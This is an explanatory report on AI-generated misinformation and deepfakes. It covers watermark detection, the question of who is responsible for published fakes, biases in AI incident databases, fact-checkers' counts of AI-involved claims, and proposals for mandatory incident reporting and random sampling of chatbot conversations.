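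A watermark is harder to remove because it is in the picture itself. In a simple version, the generator uses a secret key to choose a value wᵢ of +1 or −1 for each pixel, and adds a small amount a·wᵢ to that pixel's brightness xᵢ. The detector, which knows the key, multiplies each pixel of the picture it receives by wᵢ and takes the average:

S = (1/N) Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ.

S is close to zero in an unmarked picture, because the positive and negative terms nearly cancel, and close to a in a marked one. If the picture has a million pixels whose brightness varies around zero with a typical deviation of 50, chance moves S by only about 50/√1,000,000 = 0.05. A mark of a = 1 is far too faint to see, but it moves S by 20 times that amount. Shifting the picture by one pixel ruins this simple test, because the values no longer line up. Commercial watermarks use trained networks to survive such changes.

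The Intercept used one of these, Google's SynthID, to check the altered arrest photograph. The first check indicated that someone had altered the picture with Google's AI. Later checks, made at Google's request, gave inconsistent results, and one indicated that the image was authentic. A Google spokesperson said the company was trying to understand the discrepancy. Farid thinks someone probably used AI for the edit, but it is still unconfirmed which AI tool they used.

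The Commission's guidelines require providers to supply a means of detection as well as the mark, and the Commission wants different companies' systems to work together. Brennan Center researchers found chatbots that could not recognise AI images, and these measures would help with that problem. But a watermark detector can show only that a picture came from a participating generator. It would miss fakes made with ordinary editing software or a downloaded model that adds no mark. Signed records could be more useful for proving that a photograph is real, which would make it harder to dismiss genuine evidence as AI.

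### Who should answer for a published deepfake

The case for holding publishers responsible is that they know what they are publishing and choose to publish it. The NRSC knew that Talarico had never made the admiring comments, picked the audience and paid for the ad. A clear label would only have made the ad somewhat less effective. The NRSC is also easy to identify, unlike the makers of most anonymous hoaxes. The strongest objection is that a government able to punish false political speech would be tempted to punish its critics. Campaigns have always used actors, misleading cuts and unflattering caricatures, and opponents could use a deepfake law to keep a satirist in court until the election was over. This is a strong objection to bans but a weaker one to requiring a short label on realistic fakes. Neither measure would do much about the White House, because its own officials would have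 to enforce any federal rule against it.

A public figure who reposts a fake knows less about it than its maker but may reach far more people. The strongest reason to hold Musk responsible is that he made the Harris video more deceptive by leaving out the word "parody". Yet a general duty to check everything before sharing it would also cover millions of ordinary users, most of whom cannot identify a good fake. A duty to correct a post after learning that it is false would be easier to justify. It would have applied to Trump once news outlets reported that the Swift images were fake.

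Developers can act before a fake exists, and only they can add a mark at the moment of creation. They can also build tools that refuse a request. Gizmodo found that Copilot and Claude refused to add tears to the arrest photograph, while Gemini and ChatGPT would do it, according to Particle.news' *White House Defends AI-Altered Photo of Activist, Raising Misinformation and Accountability Fears*. But adding tears to a face is a normal request from a film-maker or cartoonist, and the developer cannot see what the customer will do with the result. A refusal also does not stop a publisher from hiring a skilled retoucher. Tools with an abusive purpose are a different matter, and the EU has banned apps that "undress" people since 2 December 2026.

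Platforms have the most control over how far a deepfake spreads. X could have labeled every repost of the Harris video, including Musk's, with a single decision. The main argument against making platforms liable is that they would protect themselves by removing anything doubtful, including parodies of politicians, which software tends to misjudge. Mendez's rulings also show that Section 230 is an obstacle to such liability in the United States, and Congress would probably have to amend it first. A platform has a weaker case against liability when it recommends a fake to people who don't follow the publisher than when it only hosts the fake, because the platform chose to recommend it.

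## What other incident records and fact-checks say about causes

Hadan and colleagues based their ranking of causes on two years of reports from a single repository. Other records of AI incidents also describe many cases of deliberate deception, though much of it is fraud rather than politics. Fact-checkers look for false claims of any kind, and most of the claims they check don't involve AI.

### Trends in the AI Incident Database

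The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* applies MIT's classification to the AI Incident Database, which has its own editors and submitters. According to the tracker, the shares of incidents caused intentionally and caused by a human rather than an AI system have both risen every year since 2021. Generators of images, voices and video now account for around half of reported incidents. The repository's overview of the full dataset classifies about half of incidents as intentional and lists making deepfake videos as the most common purpose of the AI systems involved.

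The share of deliberate incidents can rise even while accidental ones become more common. If a database had 60 accidental incidents out of 100 one year and 80 out of 200 the next, their share would drop from 60% to 40% while their number rose by a third. The tracker shows growing shares for both fraud and "false or misleading information", MIT's category for accidental falsehoods. The share of incidents attributed to a system's lack of capability or robustness has shrunk.

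Malicious actors are the largest domain in the overview, and the vast majority of incidents in it come under "fraud, scams and targeted manipulation", which MIT keeps separate from disinformation campaigns. This fits Hadan and colleagues' first cause, the abuse of AI tools, but gives little support for ranking public figures trying to sway opinion high among the causes.

MIT says the language model that assigns these labels agrees with expert consensus about as well as two human experts agree with each other. But the labels still depend on how news stories present an event. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, argue that when a system is opaque, people are more likely to blame the AI than the institutions behind it. If journalists do the same, the tracker will understate how many false answers result from human decisions.

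The database may also be collecting less evidence for each incident. It had 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in March 2025. A year later it had 1,366 incidents and 5,499 reports, according to Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*. If the two counts are comparable, the database gained fewer than two reports for each new incident, down from an earlier average of almost five. One editor, Atherton, has also added most of the incidents, so Atherton's choice of what to search for could noticeably change the shares.

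### Public reaction when nobody knows who made a fake

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), a study of which incidents led to a public response, is the source of the 2025 figures. In almost 45% of the incidents, the developer was also the deployer. This group includes 41 Tesla crashes, as much of the database is unrelated to misinformation. Neither the developer nor the deployer was known in 9.4% of incidents (about 90), and 80% of those involved deepfakes.

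Since 2023 the database's editors have tried to tag reports in which a developer or deployer officially responds to an incident. By March 2025 they had tagged 163 reports about 48 incidents, but Richards and colleagues found that only five fit the editors' own definition of an official response. The others described how victims, parents or legislators had reacted, or quoted a company's reply to a journalist or regulator. These replies often blamed a customer or another firm.

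The tags therefore work better as a rough measure of public reaction. Incidents with no known developer or deployer made up 29% of tagged incidents, about three times their share of the database. That works out to a tagged reaction for about 15% of these incidents, compared with 4% of all others. Part of the gap could exist because most deepfakes are recent and tagging began only in 2023. But even among incidents added since then, only 5.8% had a tag.

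Richards and colleagues conclude that incidents of this kind provoked the strongest demand for a response and for new laws, and suggest that people turn to legislators when there is nobody to hold to account. The conclusion is plausible, but it rests on about 14 incidents, and the best documented is a case of sexual abuse rather than misinformation. In 2023, students at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, circulated fake nude images of their classmates. Editors tagged 21 reports about the case. Parents organised meetings, and police opened an investigation but recovered none of the images.

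A case closer to misinformation involved deepfake advertisements that used Tom Hanks's likeness. Afterwards, Hanks spoke of discussions about making a person's face and voice their intellectual property.

### Records of news, political deepfakes and misuse

The OECD's monitor uses software to collect news articles and group those about the same event, without relying on submissions. A few frequent submitters therefore can't influence which incidents it records, but journalists can, because it only includes events with news coverage.

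Some collections cover only deliberate fakes, such as the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, which Christina Walker, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff introduced in 2024. Their researchers record and classify the fakes, including "cheapfakes" made with simpler tools. The database is useful for comparing political fakes with one another, but it cannot show what share of AI misinformation is political, because every entry is.

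In the same year, Nahema Marchal, Rachel Xu and colleagues at Google DeepMind analysed about 200 media reports of people misusing generative AI between January 2023 and March 2024. Most of the misuse needed little technical skill, and impersonating people was among the most common tactics. The most common goal was influencing public opinion, at 27%, ahead of fraud, which dominates the malicious incidents in the MIT tracker. The results may differ because the two groups covered different periods or defined their categories differently. Because the Google DeepMind researchers looked only for misuse, their figures cannot show whether deliberate fakes are more common than chatbots' unintentional errors.

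### How many fact-checked claims involve AI

Fact-checkers look at all kinds of false claims, so their records can show what share of the claims they check involves AI. The longest series comes from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), which sends a monthly questionnaire to fact-checking organisations across the EU and Norway. In November 2025, EDMO (2025) reported that AI-made or AI-altered content had reached a record 12% of their fact-checks. The share broke that record in December, according to EDMO's *AI-generated disinformation is on the rise* (2026). It has since stayed at or below December's level in the months with figures in EDMO's *Monthly Report no. 1* (2026) and *After Ceuta, disinformation fuels racism and religious intolerance* (2026).

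The British charity Full Fact saw a steeper rise. Its *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* (2025) says staff suspected AI in four fact-checks in November 2024 and in at least 27 in October 2025, though it does not present this as a rigorous count. *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that by October 2026, AI-generated falsehoods made up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checked.

ImageWhisperer's *Yearly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026) gives the highest figure. It describes the fact-checked claims it covers, which come from around the world, as a sample that "gives you an idea of what's out there", so it is weaker evidence than a complete monthly count.

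| Source | Period | Fact-checks or claims involving AI |
|---|---|---|
| EDMO | Brief of November 2025 | 210 of 1,722 (12%) |
| EDMO | December 2025 | 252 of 1,605 (16%) |
| EDMO | June 2026 | 210 of 1,361 (15%) |
| EDMO | September 2026 | 235 of 1,525 (15%) |
| ImageWhisperer | 1 January to 21 April 2026 | 683 of 2,189 (31%) |
| Full Fact | October 2026 | Nearly a quarter |

The European share changes with the news. It rose by four percentage points between May and June 2026, probably because people were making AI videos of fans at the men's football World Cup. It fell in August, when a migration crisis in the Spanish city of Ceuta prompted many false stories. A large news event can lower AI's share by adding falsehoods made without AI to the total.

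These percentages also depend on what fact-checkers choose to check, which tends to be claims that are spreading or could do harm. EDMO counts articles, not separate claims, so an AI image that goes viral in ten countries may count ten times. But while fact-checkers can often spot a generated video, they have little chance of telling that a chatbot wrote a false article. The true share of checked claims that involve AI could therefore be higher or lower than published.

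Fact-checkers' counts contain more evidence about motives than about technical causes. According to EDMO, people share AI content widely because social media platforms pay for engagement and because the content polarises public debate. September's examples included fake videos of floods in Nepal and Tibet and of a volcano erupting in Indonesia, probably posted for money. Someone who fakes a flood video for advertising revenue is abusing an AI tool, but the platform's payments are also part of the cause, and they are not among Hadan and colleagues' three leading causes.

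### Falsehoods that need no AI

If AI is involved in 15–31% of checked falsehoods, the other 69–85% do not involve it. *AMMeBa* (2024) describes a large survey of fact-checks about images and other media through November 2023. AI-made content had begun to spread by then, but most cases still used simple methods, especially putting a genuine picture in a false context.

The same methods were common during the war with Iran, which was the subject of 39% of European fact-checks in March 2026, according to EDMO's *Disinformation about the US–Israel war on Iran* (2026). In *Narrative war*, Chopra (2026) describes old footage and video game clips passed off as missile strikes, alongside AI-generated combat scenes. Someone exaggerating the damage from an attack can use any of the three, and reposting an old video takes no more effort than generating a new one.

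Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University made a broader version of this argument in December 2024. They examined 78 uses of AI in that year's elections and found no intent to deceive in 39. For the deceptive cases, they argued that people could have made similar content cheaply without AI. In their view, misinformation spreads mainly because people want to believe claims that support their side, so restricting AI tools would achieve little.

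Fact-checkers described a similar pattern in the 2024 British election, summarised in the title of Press Gazette's *Politicians’ claims rather than AI fakes have kept UK election fact-checkers busy*. One fake from the campaign was a screenshot of a post in which a Labour candidate seemed to compare Palestinians to rats. A politician shared it without realising it was false. Anyone can make such a screenshot with ordinary software.

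Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is weaker now than it was in 2024, because AI's share of fact-checked claims has grown and the tools have improved. Some fakes are also hard to make without AI. The fake recording of President Marcos ordering an attack on China, for example, would have required a skilled impressionist. But even a high AI share would not refute the argument, since people may use AI for fakes they would otherwise have made by hand.

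Counting posts also leaves out how far they spread and how much harm they do. Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, studied 91,452 misleading posts that users of X had flagged through Community Notes, a system in which users write and rate corrections. Compared with the other misleading posts, the AI-generated ones were more often entertainment and tended to come from smaller accounts, but they were more likely to go viral. They were also slightly less believable and less harmful. A count would therefore understate how many people saw AI fakes but might overstate their effect.

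### Full Fact's sample of AI falsehoods

Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, written with the University of Westminster, examines individual falsehoods for possible harm. The researchers collected 112 pieces of AI-made or AI-altered misinformation that circulated between January 2025 and March 2026, including videos, audio, images and false statements by chatbots. They judged that 94 (84%) gave people a substantively false or misleading understanding and that the other 18 were inaccurate only in a narrow sense.

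Full Fact chose all 112 pieces as examples of misinformation, and 84% of them were wrong about something substantial. The figure doesn't measure how much AI content is false.

The researchers then applied a model of how false information leads to harm. They judged that 46 pieces (41%) had a substantive potential to cause or contribute to a specific harm, such as vigilante violence, money lost to a scam, damage to someone's health or a loss of trust in the police. The other 66 had little or no such potential. In most cases, nobody has shown that the potential harm occurred.

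Full Fact says the collection is a snapshot and not exhaustive. It also consists of popular falsehoods, since people in the UK saw the 112 pieces tens of millions of times. Even 20 million views would average almost 180,000 per piece, while a typical chatbot answer has one reader. So the 41% should not be applied to AI falsehoods in general. The sample also can't show whether chatbots or deepfakes cause more of them, because Full Fact did not draw the pieces at random from everything people saw.

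### How news coverage changes the shares

An invented example shows how much news coverage can distort an incident record. Suppose chatbots in one country give 3 million false answers in a month, each to one person. People there also publish 20 deepfakes, and 2 million people see each one. Journalists cover 60% of the deepfakes but only about one in a million of the false answers.

Let N be the number of falsehoods of one kind and c the chance that journalists cover each of them. If every covered falsehood becomes one entry in an incident record, the expected share of deepfakes in the record is approximately

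N_d c_d / (N_d c_d + N_f c_f),

where d stands for deepfakes and f for false answers. Here N_d c_d is 20 × 0.6 = 12, and N_f c_f is 3,000,000 × 0.000001 = 3, so deepfakes make up 80% of the record.

To compare this with the number of people misled, suppose also that half of those who get a false answer believe it, since they asked the question and have no other answer, and that only 2% of the people who scroll past a deepfake do.

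| What is counted | Deepfakes | False answers | Deepfakes' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries in the record | 12 | 3 | 80% |
| Falsehoods | 20 | 3,000,000 | 0.0007% |
| Viewers | 40,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 93% |
| People misled | 800,000 | 1,500,000 | 35% |

The record's 80% happens to match the mix of fabricated content and false AI behaviour in Hadan and colleagues' sample. In this example, it is close to the share measured by viewers, but it would badly mislead a developer who wanted to know how many false statements people receive. It also makes deepfakes look like the main cause of false beliefs, although false answers mislead almost twice as many people. With different assumptions about belief, deepfakes could mislead more people than false answers do.

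The record could also change while the number of falsehoods stays the same. Suppose chatbots become a fashionable subject and the chance that a false answer makes the news rises to one in 100,000. The record then contains 30 false answers and 12 deepfakes, and the deepfakes' share drops from 80% to 29%. A researcher who saw only the record might conclude that chatbots had become much less accurate. Similarly, some of the rise in the share of deliberate incidents in the MIT tracker could reflect journalists' and editors' growing interest in deepfakes.

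Nobody knows the chances of coverage. If researchers did, they could correct for them by dividing each count by its chance. In the original example, 12 / 0.6 gives 20 deepfakes, and 3 / 0.000001 gives 3 million false answers. But one extra news story about a false answer would raise the second estimate by a million, and in about one month in 20, no false answer would make the news and the estimate would be zero.

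### What compulsory reports would add

A legal duty to report incidents would make the record depend less on journalists. It could also require companies to hand over their logs and test results, which would help investigators find the cause. Companies have volunteered very little of this information. In the five official responses that Richards and colleagues found, the companies promised to learn from the incident but did not explain what they had learnt or would change.

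Official investigations can reveal far more about causes. Richards and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Carl Macrae of the first pedestrian death caused by an autonomous vehicle. Macrae identified 24 sources of risk, including organisational and cultural ones, partly because public authorities had investigated the crash and published the details. Most incidents in the AI Incident Database have had no such investigation.

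But a company can report only what it knows about. If a chatbot gives a user the wrong date for a historical event and the user believes it, neither the user nor the developer has any reason to report it. A reporting duty would also miss an anonymous person who makes a deepfake with a downloaded model, unless platforms had to report the fakes they carried. A law that covered every false answer would produce millions of reports, most of them trivial. If it covered only serious harm, the total number of false answers would remain unknown.

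### What random samples of conversations would add

To learn how often chatbots give false answers, an independent team could draw conversations at random from a company's logs and check the factual claims in them. If reviewers find false answers in a share p of n conversations, the usual 95% margin of error is

±1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n).

With 200 false answers in a sample of 10,000 conversations, the estimated rate is 2%, give or take about 0.3 percentage points. That margin would be almost the same whether the service handled ten million conversations a day or a billion. It does not include reviewers' mistakes, which could matter more.

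A random sample could also help show why the answers were false. For each of the 200, the team could repeat the question without the pages the chatbot had fetched. If the error disappeared in 80 cases, the fetched pages would account for about 40% of the false answers, give or take seven points. The team would need access to the training text to trace the other errors. Even so, no incident record can provide a comparable breakdown.

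Existing tests of chatbots do not sample the questions people really ask. Full Fact's 2026 trial found 39 major errors in five months, but it asked only about false claims that were already circulating. OpenAI and Google also objected that the charity had used developer interfaces instead of the consumer products, and Google said its website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. A sample of real conversations would answer both objections because it would represent ordinary use.

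Random samples are poor at finding rare disasters. If one conversation in a million falsely accused a real person of murder, a sample of 10,000 would have only about a 1% chance of containing one. Reviewers could include more conversations that name a person, then give them less weight when calculating the overall rate. They would still need incident records to find the most unusual cases. To measure deepfakes, a platform could draw a random sample of views instead of posts, so that a video's chance of being chosen was proportional to its number of views.

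Full Fact notes that no independent, public-interest system evaluates how accurate these services are, and it is developing a benchmark to help fill the gap. A benchmark can compare chatbots on the same questions, but only the companies can supply a random sample of what people ask. Privacy is the main obstacle to sharing one, since conversations may contain medical details or confidential work. Removing names would protect users, but reviewers could no longer check statements about real people, including false accusations like the one against Bernklau.
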